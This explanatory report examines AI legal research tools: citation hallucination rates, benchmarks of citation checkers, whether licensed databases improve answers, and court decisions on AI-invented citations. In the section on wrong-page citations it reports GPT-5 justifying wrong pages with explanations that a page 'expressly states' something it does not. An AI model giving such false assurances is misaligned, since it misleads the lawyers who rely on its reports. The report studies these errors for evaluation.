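Hicks (2026) writes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that users can also connect an AI assistant to CourtListener so that it looks up cases as it works. Free Law Project is also building a free citator and testing it on examples of good and bad law that more than 80 volunteer legal experts helped prepare. Hicks says that Citation Lookup does not check whether a case supports the point, and recommends a careful read for that.

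A failed lookup does not prove a case is fake. In LawSites' *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI* (2025), the legal journalist Bob Ambrogi tried a commercial checker that relies on CourtListener. The checker flagged all the invented cases in the 2023 New York brief and a couple that he had added to one of his own old briefs.

But the checker also flagged several real cases. Some had only a Westlaw number, and the checker displayed the same message for these as for the fakes. It rejected another case because Ambrogi had abbreviated "United States Department of Justice" to "U.S. Dep't of Justice". The two versions of the name were 71.7% similar, and the checker required 80%. Ambrogi didn't mind, since he would rather recheck a few good citations than miss a bad one.

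Finding a case in a database does not fully prove that it is real. Westlaw and Lexis briefly held the full text of *Varghese*, one of the invented cases from the New York scandal, with links to other invented cases. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the publishers removed the text within a few days and now have a process for such cases.

### Newer models still invent cases

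In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested whether newer models make these lookups unnecessary. They gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. They modeled the requests on real filings that contained invented citations. One request was for an objection to a recommendation that a court deny a woman a fee waiver.

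The models produced more than 8,000 citations, which the researchers checked in CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or its name did not match the reference. The hallucination rate fell from around 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1.

Newer models also cite more cases per document, so a reader has more to check. They tend to cite less famous cases than GPT-3.5 did, but that probably does not explain the recent rise, because GPT-4o cited the most obscure cases and had the lowest rate.

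GPT-5.1 is about a year old, and current models may do better or worse. The result contrasts with the Thai test described earlier, in which the best models almost never cited a nonexistent law. Anyone who uses the general models in Lexis+ with Protégé may still need to look up the models' citations.

### A checker that can search

Liu and colleagues then built LePhantomCite, a test for citation checkers. It has 1,300 excerpts with 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 are faulty. A thousand excerpts come from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers could have used ChatGPT. The researchers inserted errors into half of these. The other 300 excerpts are language models' statements of what a case decided. The researchers checked these statements against Westlaw and found that only 42 were correct.

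The table shows the five types of error, with the share of each that two of the systems detected.

| Error | Number | Example | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case does not exist | 158 | A reference to a made-up series of law reports | 100% | 94% |
| Name and reference do not match | 189 | *Cinel v. Connick* becomes *Boone v. Vinson* | 100% | 84% |
| Altered quotation | 167 | "falls within those carve-outs" becomes "resides within those exclusions" | 95% | 72% |
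| Wrong pinpoint | 177 | Page 514 becomes page 511 | 53% | 4% |
| Misstated holding | 416 | A rule about one statute becomes a rule about the Eighth Amendment | 83% | 66% |

The perfect score on nonexistent cases is partly due to the test's design, because the researchers invented the names of the law reports in these citations. A chatbot's fake citation usually names a real series, which makes it harder to spot. The citations with mismatched names are closer to what a chatbot produces, and GPT-5 caught all of those too.

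GPT-5 ran in a system that allowed up to 30 steps per excerpt. At each step it could look up a citation in CourtListener, open an opinion, search the opinion for a phrase or search the web. It then updated a record of which citations, quotations and statements were correct, hallucinated or still pending. Claude Opus 4.8 ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, with access to CourtListener and the web.

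GPT-5 flagged 84.4% of the errors with these tools and 58.2% without them. However, only 40.8% of its flags were right, so it raised about three false alarms for every two errors it found.

Researchers often combine the two figures into an F1 score, using the same formula as for citation recall and precision:

F1 = 2 × 0.408 × 0.844 / (0.408 + 0.844) = 0.55, or 55.0%

The F1 formula pulls the score toward the lower figure, so a checker cannot score well just by flagging everything. Claude Code had a higher F1 than GPT-5, 68.8%, because 76.1% of its flags were right, but it missed more than a third of the errors (its detection recall was 62.8%). A lawyer about to file a brief might reasonably prefer GPT-5 despite its lower score, and accept the extra work of checking false flags.

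Both systems did worst on pinpoint citations. In Liu and colleagues' figures, five of the six systems did worse on pinpoints than on misstated holdings, although Liu and colleagues conclude that misstated holdings are the hardest errors to detect. They attribute the weakness on pinpoints mainly to the free database. Of the opinions the checkers retrieved, 19.9% had no usable text or no page numbers.

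GPT-5 also ran out of steps on 29.5% of the excerpts, and in 39.7% it looked up the same citation more than once. Checking a full brief could be much harder than the test, because half of the excerpts had no more than two citations, while the longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000.

The checker still found more than ten mistakes that lawyers had made in the original briefs. One brief gave volume 216 instead of 276, and another cited *Plyler v. Doe*, a well-known Supreme Court case, as "Plyer v. Doe".

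### The right case, the wrong page

To test whether missing page numbers are the only reason checkers do badly on pinpoints, Verma gave models the text of the cited page and the paragraph that cited it. The models only had to decide whether the page supported the claim.

Verma took real citations from court opinions and legal briefs and changed each one to point to an unrelated case, another case cited in the same document, or a different page of the right case. The table shows the range of detection recall across 14 configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

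| Change | Court opinions | Briefs |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated case | 95–100% | 93–100% |
| Another case from the same document | 74–93% | Not tested |
| Wrong page of the right case | 37–61% | 52–83% |

So better access to the text would not solve the problem on its own, and a more capable model might not either. Claude Opus 4.6 caught fewer wrong pages than either of the cheaper Claude Sonnet models. GPT-5.4 caught 48.5% of wrong pages in court opinions, and extra reasoning raised that to only 59.8%.

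In one of its mistakes, GPT-5 accepted a citation to the wrong page. A court opinion had quoted an earlier case on the principle that "statements must be analyzed in context". Verma changed the page number from 364 to 371, where the earlier case describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City. In its explanation, GPT-5 quoted a supporting sentence that is not on that page.

Roughly two-thirds of the wrong pages that GPT-5 missed came with an explanation that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something it does not. These explanations could persuade a busy lawyer not to open the page, even though they are supposed to help a reviewer check the result.

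A plain text search could have caught many of these errors. Most of the wrong-page examples included a quotation, and in 92% of the ones with quotations that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words were not on the cited page. A text search would raise some false alarms, for example when a lawyer had marked a small change with brackets, but it cannot invent a sentence. It makes sense to run that search first and use the model for claims in the writer's own words.

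Verma also tried telling the models to check for the quoted words and to judge only the cited page. In court opinions, this raised the share of wrong-page citations that the models caught by 10 to 28 percentage points. But it also raised the false positive rate, the share of good citations wrongly flagged, by 1 to 25 points.

The detection figures may be slightly too low. Three legal analysts reviewed a small sample of Verma's examples and agreed with 88% of the labels for court opinions and 84% for briefs. Some of the "wrong" pages may therefore support the claim, in which case a model was right to accept them.

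### What this means for 1,000 citations

In Verma's test on court opinions, Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 36.5% of citations to the wrong page and 4.1% of good citations. Suppose a law firm uses it to check 1,000 citations, of which 20 point to the wrong page. At those rates, it would catch about 7 of the 20 errors and wrongly flag about 40 of the 980 good citations.

The next table compares this with other checkers from the same test. "Strict" means the model received Verma's instruction to check the quotation and the page.

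| Checker | Errors found | Errors missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 | 13 | 40 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict | 10 | 10 | 50 | 17% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 12 | 8 | 128 | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 8 | 342 | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, strict | 16 | 4 | 357 | 4% |

GPT-5.4 would find about five more errors than Claude Opus 4.6 did with the ordinary instructions, but it would also raise 88 more false alarms. GPT-4o, a much older model, would find no more errors than GPT-5.4 and raise over 200 more false alarms. The strict instruction is worth using with Claude, since it finds three more errors with only ten more false alarms.

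Whether the extra false alarms are worth it depends on how long they take to clear. At five minutes per flag, a lawyer would spend about four hours on the 47 flags from Claude and almost 12 hours on the 140 from GPT-5.4. Checking all 1,000 citations by hand would take 83 hours, so even the more sensitive checker would save most of that time.

The errors that Claude's first check misses are the larger concern. Of the 953 citations it leaves unflagged, 13 would still be wrong. That is 1.3%, compared with 2% before the check, so a reader can be only slightly more confident in the page number of an unflagged citation.

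The share of correct flags also depends on how common errors are. If 200 of the 1,000 citations were wrong, 69% of Claude's flags would be right instead of 15%, with no change in the checker. About a quarter of the citations in LePhantomCite were faulty. The share of correct flags would probably be much lower on an ordinary brief, where most citations are good.

These estimates are rough because the 20 errors are an assumption and Verma's false positive rates come from citations both with and without pinpoints. But a buyer could do the same calculation for any checker whose vendor disclosed its detection recall and false positive rate.

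### Checkers on the market

LexisNexis announced Shepard's Verify in May 2026. It finds citations in text written by a lawyer or an AI system and flags any it cannot verify in the company's sources. The company says this confirms that the cited authority "exists and is retrievable". LawSites' *LexisNexis Expands Lexis+ with Protégé* (2026) infers from this wording that the tool cannot confirm that a case supports the point it is cited for.

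According to Artificial Lawyer's *Clearbrief Launches Anti-Hallucination Feature* (2025), Thomson Reuters added a similar Westlaw feature in September 2025 that can reveal unverifiable citations in someone else's document. Thomson Reuters (2026) says its CoCounsel also has a setting for judges and clerks that provides linked citations and checks them with KeyCite.

Some smaller companies also try to check support. Clearbrief's Cite Check Report, which works inside Microsoft Word, flags missing cases and gives a low score to a source that may not support the sentence. It does not use generative AI, so it should not produce invented explanations like GPT-5's. But the score appears to depend on how close the source and the sentence are in meaning. The wrong page of the right case may also be close in meaning, so the score could miss some of the errors that Verma's models missed.

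Filevine, which sells software for managing legal cases, released a more ambitious checker in September 2026. It lists each claim in a brief beside what the cited opinion contains. In one brief, a lawyer had written that a federal appeals court ruled against policies requiring employees to be "100% healed" before returning to work. The checker reported that the phrase appeared in the opinion only in the plaintiff's request to return.

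Legal Tech Monitor's *Filevine Takes on Shepard's and KeyCite* (2026) describes an unpublished paper in which Filevine tested the checker on 68 filings where judges had identified possible AI hallucinations. Of 2,073 citations, the checker verified 61.8% and flagged 38.2%, including 8.4% with severe problems such as a misstated holding or a nonexistent case. Filevine says that where a court had flagged a bad citation, the checker caught the same defect.

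That is encouraging, but the reported results do not show how many of the roughly 790 flags were right. Some flags were for sources the checker could not open. Filevine also chose only briefs with known problems, so the test cannot show how many false alarms a lawyer would get on a good brief. None of the companies described here appears to have published both the share of bad citations its checker catches and the share of good citations it wrongly flags.

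### Is the case still good law?

A citation can pass all five checks even if a later court has overruled the case it cites. Hicks points to research by Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside. Citators are meant to flag such cases, but they disagree with one another more often than many lawyers realize.

In 2018 Paul Hellyer, a law librarian at William & Mary, examined 357 pairs of cases in which at least one of three citators recorded that the later case treated the earlier one negatively. All three recorded negative treatment in only 53 pairs, or 15%. Legal Tech Monitor reports that Hellyer found failure rates of 33% for Shepard's, 38% for KeyCite and 72% for BCite, Bloomberg's citator. These rates apply only to that sample, and the citators may have changed since.

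Filevine, which brought up Hellyer's study, sells a competing citator. The user highlights a passage, and the software looks for later opinions that conflict with it, even if they never cite the case, so it could catch conflicts that a conventional citator would miss. But a lawyer who highlights one passage might not learn that a court had reversed the case on another issue. The company suggested that highlighting the whole opinion would probably reveal the reversal, but acknowledged it had not tested this.

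### When the checker cannot open the case

American court opinions are in the public domain, but no single free service has them all. The federal courts' system charges by the page, and a search in a commercial database can cost up to $100. CourtListener, a free service, could not find 2,854 (about 10%) of the 27,949 citations in the briefs that Liu and colleagues collected. Most of the missing citations used Westlaw or Lexis numbers. Free copies may also lack the official page numbers, which come from commercial publishers' editions.

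A checker that treats every case it can't find as a fake will wrongly flag citations from honest lawyers. The LePhantomCite test included 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as hallucinated, GPT-5 flagged 25.0%, and Claude Code flagged about 11%.

When a lookup failed, the better systems tried other searches before deciding whether to accept the citation. One brief cited *Walters v. Benedict College* by its Westlaw number, which CourtListener did not recognize. GPT-5 accepted the citation after searching the web and finding a federal court document that cited the same case. Claude Code often found the opinion itself in CourtListener by other means, though this did not confirm that the Westlaw number was right.

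Companies can partly work around the gaps. Filevine starts with CourtListener's opinions and licenses the references and page numbers they lack. Clearbrief matches Westlaw numbers to cases in its own databases, according to LawSites' *Clearbrief Launches Cite Check Report* (2025). This work costs money, which puts free tools at a disadvantage.

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters already have the opinions, the page numbers and a citator, so they are better placed than anyone else to build a checker that reads the cited page. Outside developers face contractual restrictions as well as subscription fees. The LexisNexis terms described earlier, for instance, let customers put LexisNexis material into another company's AI tool only for incidental use.

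CanLII, a free public database, has judgments from all Canadian courts. A tribunal in Ontario wrote that checking whether a cited case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". American courts cannot assume that someone without a subscription can check a case so easily. However, Liu and colleagues note that CanLII does not allow automated access by AI agents, so outside developers cannot use it to build a free checker.

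## Does licensed data make answers more reliable?

Publishers argue that their databases make AI answers more reliable than a general chatbot's. A direct test would put the same questions to the same model twice, once with a licensed database and once with only free sources. Nobody appears to have published such a test for law, medicine or news. The closest test is from finance, where a good database made a very large difference. The legal evidence is more mixed, partly because most of the underlying documents are free.

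### The same models with and without a financial database

In *FinRetrieval*, Kim and Huang (2026) gave AI agents 500 questions about companies' published figures. One question was how much amortization of intangible assets Stryker, a medical device maker, recorded in 2020. The agents could always search the web. In some runs they could also search a database from Daloopa, a financial data company whose analysts link each figure to the report it came from.

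| Model | Correct with web search only | Correct with the database as well |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19.8% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.2% | 90.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.8% | 89.2% |

Kim and Huang work for Daloopa and took both the questions and the answer key from its database, so the database contained every answer. A researcher's ordinary list of questions would include some whose answers it doesn't contain.

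Claude's low score without the database is also partly due to its search tool, which returned only short excerpts from web pages. The other two models could open whole pages and read tables in PDF files. Kim and Huang counted a refusal as a wrong answer, and Claude refused 55% of the time when it had only the web. The database therefore raised Claude's accuracy more than it reduced the model's false statements.

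### Free documents also help

In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), Drozdov, Chen and colleagues at Vals AI ran a similar experiment in law, but with free sources. Fifteen practicing attorneys wrote and checked 413 questions about US law. In one, a Virginia trucking company leases two refrigerated trailers that break down, and the manufacturer goes bankrupt. The company wants to know whether it can stop paying the leasing company.

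The attorneys listed the points each answer had to contain, about nine on average. An answer passed only if it contained all of them and its cited sources checked out. Thirteen models answered both with web search and CourtListener, the free collection of court opinions, and without tools. The table shows four of these models.

| Model | Passed, from memory | Passed, with tools | Partial credit, from memory | Partial credit, with tools |
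|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.7% | 42.9% | 63.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.8% | 40.0% | 57.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.5% | 20.8% | 60.8% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2.2% | 12.6% | 42.6% | 68.0% |

Without search tools, the models got much of the law right but rarely produced a complete answer with valid sources. The comparison slightly favors the tools, because the models without them had to answer in a single step. GPT-5.4 graded the answers, and in a test of its grading it matched the majority of a panel of attorneys on 87.4% of the points.

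The test did not include Westlaw or Lexis, so it can't show whether a licensed database would raise the best model's score above 42.9%.

### Three legal products against ChatGPT

In October 2025, an earlier Vals AI study, *VLAIR*, compared ChatGPT with the commercial research services of three smaller legal AI companies, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage.

Vals AI's first report, from February 2025, covered CoCounsel, Vincent AI, Harvey and Oliver, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025). In most of the study's seven tasks, the product already has the document it needs, so these tasks provide little evidence about the value of a database.

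For the October study, law firms including Reed Smith and Paul Weiss supplied 200 research questions with model answers. Vals AI later dropped one question because of an error. The vendors did not see the questions in advance. Lawyers at a US firm also answered the questions and could use any research tool except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians then graded the answers, at least two to each answer, without knowing who or what had written them.

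| Criterion | What the graders assessed | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether the answer is right, without errors or misleading omissions | 50% |
| Authoritativeness | Whether it cites relevant, valid sources, including those in the model answer | 40% |
| Appropriateness | Whether it is clear enough to share with a colleague or client | 10% |

The legal products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80%. The lawyers scored 71%, according to LawNext. ChatGPT was on average more accurate than the legal products on five of the ten question types.

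The legal products averaged 76% on authoritativeness, against ChatGPT's 70%. That lead adds only 2.4 points to the overall score, because authoritativeness counts for 40% of it. The four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%.

These percentages are the share of possible points that each product earned. Graders gave each answer zero to three points, with two for an answer that reached the right conclusion with minor errors. A product would score 80% if 40% of its answers earned three points and 60% earned two, in which case every answer would reach the right conclusion but most would have minor errors. It would also score 80% if a fifth of its answers were completely wrong and the rest were perfect. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) takes accuracy of about 80% to mean that roughly one answer in five contains errors,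 but the score alone doesn't establish that.

### What the legal products did better

In one question, Vals AI asked which US states require hospitals to use a standard application form for financial assistance. Three states did until Colorado's law lapsed on July 1, 2025, just as Vals AI began collecting answers. ChatGPT correctly named the two states that still had such a law, but it cited only an article. The legal products missed at least one of the three states, and none mentioned Colorado.

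The legal products did better on a question about where to find the 2025–2026 limits on campaign contributions. All three gave the right answer, though some cited a weaker source than the official notice. ChatGPT suggested checking the Federal Election Commission's website.

Vals AI concludes that proprietary databases make a difference, "even if composed mainly of publicly available data". The sources in the study's published sample answers are all on free websites, such as those of Cornell University and Justia. If the rest are similar, the legal products' lead comes more from choosing the right source than from having documents that ChatGPT could not reach. The lead could also come from differences in models, instructions or search software, which the study did not hold constant.

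### The largest databases were absent

LawNext reports that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in to the test. vLex agreed to enter Vincent AI but withdrew before publication, and said the test was not designed for enterprise AI tools.

The study therefore provides no direct evidence about the databases that lawyers use most, or about KeyCite and Shepard's. The six-point lead of three young companies could understate the benefit of a larger collection with decades of editing. It could also overstate that benefit, because Vals AI lets any vendor withdraw before publication and a vendor with a poor score has a reason to do so. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is a customer.

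### A trial with law students

Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues ran the first randomized trial of a retrieval-based legal tool and released the results in March 2025 (*AI-Powered Lawyering*, 2026). They gave 127 law students six assignments, such as drafting a persuasive letter or analyzing a complaint. The students worked with Vincent AI, which searches vLex's legal database; with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, which had no retrieval; or without AI.

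The researchers found 3 hallucinations in work done with Vincent AI, 4 in work done without AI and 11 in work done with o1-preview. vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025) advertised that Vincent AI hallucinated "even fewer" times than humans, but a difference of one hallucination is too small to be meaningful.

The difference between 3 and 11 is more interesting but still uncertain. If the two tools were equally prone to hallucinate and students used them equally often, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 6% of the time. The counts also include only errors left in the finished assignments, so they depend on how many the students noticed and removed.

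Students who used o1-preview did better work in other respects. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports that o1-preview raised the overall quality of four of the six assignments by about 10% to 28%, compared with 8% to 15% for Vincent AI. o1-preview also improved the legal analysis in three of the six. The evidence that either tool improved accuracy was mixed.

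The trial supports the claim that retrieval keeps invented material out of legal work. It can't show that vLex's collection was responsible, because a free collection of cases might have had the same effect. Both tools are two years old, and legal services now routinely combine reasoning models with retrieval.

### Which part of the data prevents which error?

"Better data" covers several things that a publisher might provide, and each could prevent a different error.

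| What the publisher provides | Error it could prevent |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Missing the document that settles the question |
| Currency | Stating a rule that has since changed |
| Authenticity | Citing a document that does not exist |
| Editors' summaries and labels | Finding the wrong document or misreading a long one |
| Status flags, such as a citator's | Relying on an overruled case or a retracted paper |
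| The right to show the passage | Leaving the reader unable to check the answer |

**Coverage** matters because models often fail to detect that the right source is missing. *Commit or Abstain?* tests this by giving models passages from court opinions that cite an earlier case and asking them to pick the earlier case's holding (what it decided) from a list of real holdings. In 1,670 items, the right holding was not on the list, so the correct choice was "none". On these items, six generative models still picked a holding 38% to 86% of the time. They were mostly small, cheap models with little time to reason, so the strongest models may do better. The most cautious system tested, which produces probabilities instead of text, picked a wrong holding 30% of the time, but it also rejected 26% of the lists that contained the right one.

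A larger database makes this situation rarer than it is for a small collection like Ask Practical Law AI's.

**Currency** has the clearest evidence of the six. LLRX describes a law school exam in which OpenAI's o3 applied the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts deferred to government agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes. The Supreme Court had overruled *Chevron* in June 2024, a month after the model's training data ended. In Prior and colleagues' German tests, models did much better on recently changed law when they had a date-stamped collection of statutes than when they used web search.

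A dated collection of statutes takes work to maintain, but the statutes are public. The open web can also be more current than a publisher's database. In the October 2025 study, ChatGPT had better sources than the legal products only on the type of question that needed the latest information.

**Authenticity** is hard to achieve without a collection of source documents, but any genuine collection can easily provide it, including a free one. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested 21 models on supplying case citations from memory, and even the best scored below 7 out of 100. Telling the models to admit uncertainty prevented some confidently invented citations but did not produce more correct ones.

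Nobody appears to have measured the effect of editors' summaries by removing them and asking the same questions again. Reuter and colleagues' experiment on contracts suggests that summaries can help, but a language model wrote those summaries.

The finance test shows that editors' labels can also cause errors. Daloopa names a financial year after the calendar year in which it starts, so the year that ended in March 2023 is "2022FY". When asked about that year, Claude requested "2023FY" and got a real figure for the wrong year. Confusion over periods caused 29 of the 46 errors that Claude made with the database. Kim and Huang think better documentation could prevent most of them.

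LLRX considers curated databases with citators to be the real advantage of legal services, which is plausible, but there is little direct evidence that a citator's status flags make answers more reliable. In *Legal Research Bench*, the models had no commercial citator, yet they passed 28.7% of the 66 questions that depended on whether a rule was still good law, about the same as the 27.2% they passed overall. Those questions may have been easier in other ways, so this does not show that a citator is useless. Magesh and colleagues' results are a better reason for caution, because Westlaw sometimes stated overruled rules even though it had the KeyCite citator.

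**The right to show the passage** gives the reader a chance to catch a mistake, though it does not make the answer more accurate. The October 2025 study could not measure this benefit because Vals AI removed links to the products' own databases, to hide which product had written an answer, but kept links to public sites. Graders could therefore open ChatGPT's sources more easily than a legal product's.

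### Training on professional documents

A publisher can also train a model on its documents. Training makes the model more likely to produce text like the documents but, unlike search, does not give it a copy that it can open, quote and cite.

In medicine, specially trained models have sometimes hallucinated more than general ones. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) used a test called Med-HALT, which includes a task that gives the model the web address of a medical paper and asks for the title. PMC-LLaMA, trained on a free archive of biomedical papers, and MedAlpaca, trained on medical questions and clinical text, hallucinated around 60% of the time. General models such as o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 did much better.

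This result shows that medical training was no substitute for a better model, but it doesn't prove that the training caused the hallucinations. The medical models were adapted from LLaMA, which is older and much weaker than the general models in the test. A fairer test would compare each medical model with the version of LLaMA it started from. Web search gave one Gemini model the best result in the test but helped o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 less.

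*Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with the median general model free of hallucinations 76.6% of the time and the median medical model 51.3%. Ordinary accuracy did not differ significantly, at 85.2% for the general model and 88.7% for the medical one. One explanation it offers is that narrow training strongly biases a model toward particular findings.

*Thomson Reuters Built Its Own AI Model* (Hron and Schwarz, 2026) describes Thomson, an open model that the company trained further on material from Westlaw, Practical Law and Reuters. The company has used less than 10% of its content so far. On LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, Thomson scored 0.823, compared with 0.818 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.832 for GPT-5.5. Thomson came first on a harder set of legal questions.

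Those are good results for a model that the company describes as much smaller than its rivals. But Hron and Schwarz, who both work for Thomson Reuters, do not give scores for the open model that Thomson started from, so readers cannot tell how much the licensed content added.

### Is the data or the model decisive?

Thomson Reuters argues that general models cannot reliably meet its standard of accuracy and accountability on their own, according to PPC Land's *Thomson Reuters plugs Claude into CoCounsel Legal with MCP* (2026). The finance test is better evidence that data matters than anything the company has published. The best and worst models were 51 percentage points apart when they had only the web, but within two points of each other when they had the database. A model that has never seen a company's inventory figure cannot work it out by reasoning.

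The company also points to the lawyers who maintain its content and test its products. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) reports that attorneys compared CoCounsel Legal's work with an expert's on 50 long assignments and judged CoCounsel's better on nearly 40% of them. Alexander, who works for Thomson Reuters, gives no result for the same system without the company's content, so the comparison cannot show what the content contributed.

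*Legal Research Bench* gives the best evidence that the model matters more than the sources. All thirteen models had the same sources, yet the share of answers that passed ranged from 12.6% to 42.9%. Searching more did not guarantee a higher pass rate. Claude Opus 4.8 came first with about 29 tool calls per question, while Kimi K2.6 made about 112 and only 15.5% of its answers passed. On the question about the trailers, Kimi made 174 calls and its answer covered every required point, but the answer failed because it cited no authority.

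The models did worst on questions that required reconciling several or conflicting authorities, passing 20.4% of them and 29.9% of the rest. A model that finds both sides of a conflict still has to determine which authority controls.

Rayan Krishnan of Vals AI also credits the models for ChatGPT's strong results in the October 2025 study. In Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval*, Krishnan says the models have become very good at using the web and hallucinate less, and that the remaining gap in sources may narrow.

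Whether licensed data makes answers more reliable probably depends on the question. It matters most when someone needs a single fact that is hard to find elsewhere, because the service can answer correctly only if its database contains that fact. If the sources are already available and the hard part is applying them, a better model will probably help more than a larger collection. Much legal research involves applying available sources, and American cases and statutes are public. The publishers' argument is therefore weaker in law than the finance test might suggest, except where their editing or dating makes the right source easier to find.

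### Connecting a general model to a licensed database

Since May 2026, users have been able to connect Claude to Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel Legal and to the free CourtListener, according to LawNext's *Two Legal Research Providers Launch MCP Integrations with Claude* (2026). The connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking AI models to outside tools and data. They seem to offer an easy way to run the missing experiment, which would keep the model and questions the same and change only the database.

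But Claude hands the legal work to CoCounsel and passes back the results rather than searching Westlaw itself, according to Thomson Reuters' *CoCounsel Legal MCP connector*. A comparison with CourtListener would therefore test CoCounsel's whole system against Claude's own research. A user also needs a CoCounsel license, and Anthropic's *CoCounsel Legal* warns that Thomson Reuters may change or withdraw the pilot at any time. Output that contains Thomson Reuters content remains the company's content, which could matter to a researcher who wants to publish the answers.

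Thomson Reuters could run a cleaner test. Hron and Schwarz describe in-house software that connects models either to Westlaw and Practical Law or to the Brave web search engine. The company used it to compare the Thomson model, using the company's databases, with leading general models using the web, on 53 questions written by its own experts. It reports that Thomson's answers were more complete and that their citations supported their claims better. The graders were language models that the company had calibrated against its experts' scores.

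That comparison changes both the model and the documents. Running Claude Opus 4.8 on the same 53 questions, once with Westlaw and once with Brave, would separate their effects. Fifty-three questions would be too few to detect a small difference, but an effect as large as the one in the finance test would be obvious.

LexisNexis has come closer to such a test, at least in design. Its paper *What We Learned from Evaluating MCP-Based Workflows for Authoritative Legal AI* describes comparing configurations side by side before connecting LexisNexis content to an outside model. One criterion is whether the user can tell which parts of an answer rest on LexisNexis content and which the model generated independently. A connected general model can combine both in one paragraph, although the licensed database supports only the parts drawn from it.

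## Does checking by users work, and who answers for the errors?

American courts hold the lawyer who signs a filing responsible for all the citations in it, whichever program supplied them. Vendors tell customers to check the sources. Lawyers still file unchecked AI-written text that contains errors, and at least one did so because she thought the software had already checked it.

### More than 2,000 court decisions

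*Mata v. Avianca* is a 2023 New York case about court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Federal rules require what lawyers argue to rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. Hicks recounts that Judge P. Kevin Castel wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'". The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty. He found bad faith partly because the two lawyers had made misleading statements to the court.

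In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started a public database of court decisions involving hallucinated material. He includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on such material, usually fake citations (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*). The database held 2,334 cases on November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Many entries record only a warning, so the total is not a count of sanctions.

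Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, broke down the American entries on October 12, 2026.

| American entries | Number |
|---|---|
| All | 1,492 |
| People representing themselves | 885 |
| Lawyers | 587 |
| Lawyers, with the AI tool named | 117 |
| Lawyers, with ChatGPT or another GPT model named | about 57 |
| Lawyers, with a product sold to lawyers named | roughly 30 to 40 |

Most entries therefore involve people without a lawyer, and nobody recorded which tool most of the lawyers used. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) also reports that chatbots were the most common source of the errors.

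The table can't provide an error rate for any product. ChatGPT has far more users than CoCounsel or Lexis, so it would appear more often even if it were equally reliable, and nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with each. The database is also more likely to include errors that are easy to notice, such as nonexistent cases. Licensed services probably misuse real cases more often than they invent them, so the database may understate their share of errors.

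The number of cases seems to be falling. Liu and colleagues found that filings with fabricated citations were increasing every year, but Robert reports newer figures from Charlotin: 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools, and doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

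Some of this decline may disappear as he adds older decisions. The database grew by 150 cases between October 12 and November 23, more than the 117 he had logged for the whole quarter. The errors may also be getting harder to spot. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a February 2026 opinion in which the Fifth Circuit federal appeals court observed that the problem now often appears as false quotations or statements of law.

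### What lawyers have to check

The American Bar Association (ABA) addressed AI in Formal Opinion 512 in 2024. According to Vaquill, the ABA tells managing lawyers to set clear policies for their firms and says the amount of checking needed depends on the tool and the task. This seems to allow lighter checking of a more reliable tool.

In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that lawyers must verify the citations and propositions they submit, whatever tools they use. It added that the risk of inaccuracy remains even with tools "sponsored by trusted legal technology providers", citing the Stanford and Yale test of Lexis and Westlaw. The court based the rule on lawyers' existing duties of competence and honesty toward the court, so it did not need to create a new duty for AI.

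In *Farris*, the court found that the lawyer fell short of their obligations by relying on "staff", rather than an attorney, to supervise the AI's work.

### The brief written with CoCounsel

John Farris had pleaded guilty to drug charges and was appealing a sentencing increase for leading others in the crime. His court-appointed lawyer had a staff member upload documents from the lower court to Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, which produced a first draft of the brief. The lawyer then spent six hours adding to it, and prepared the reply brief the same way.

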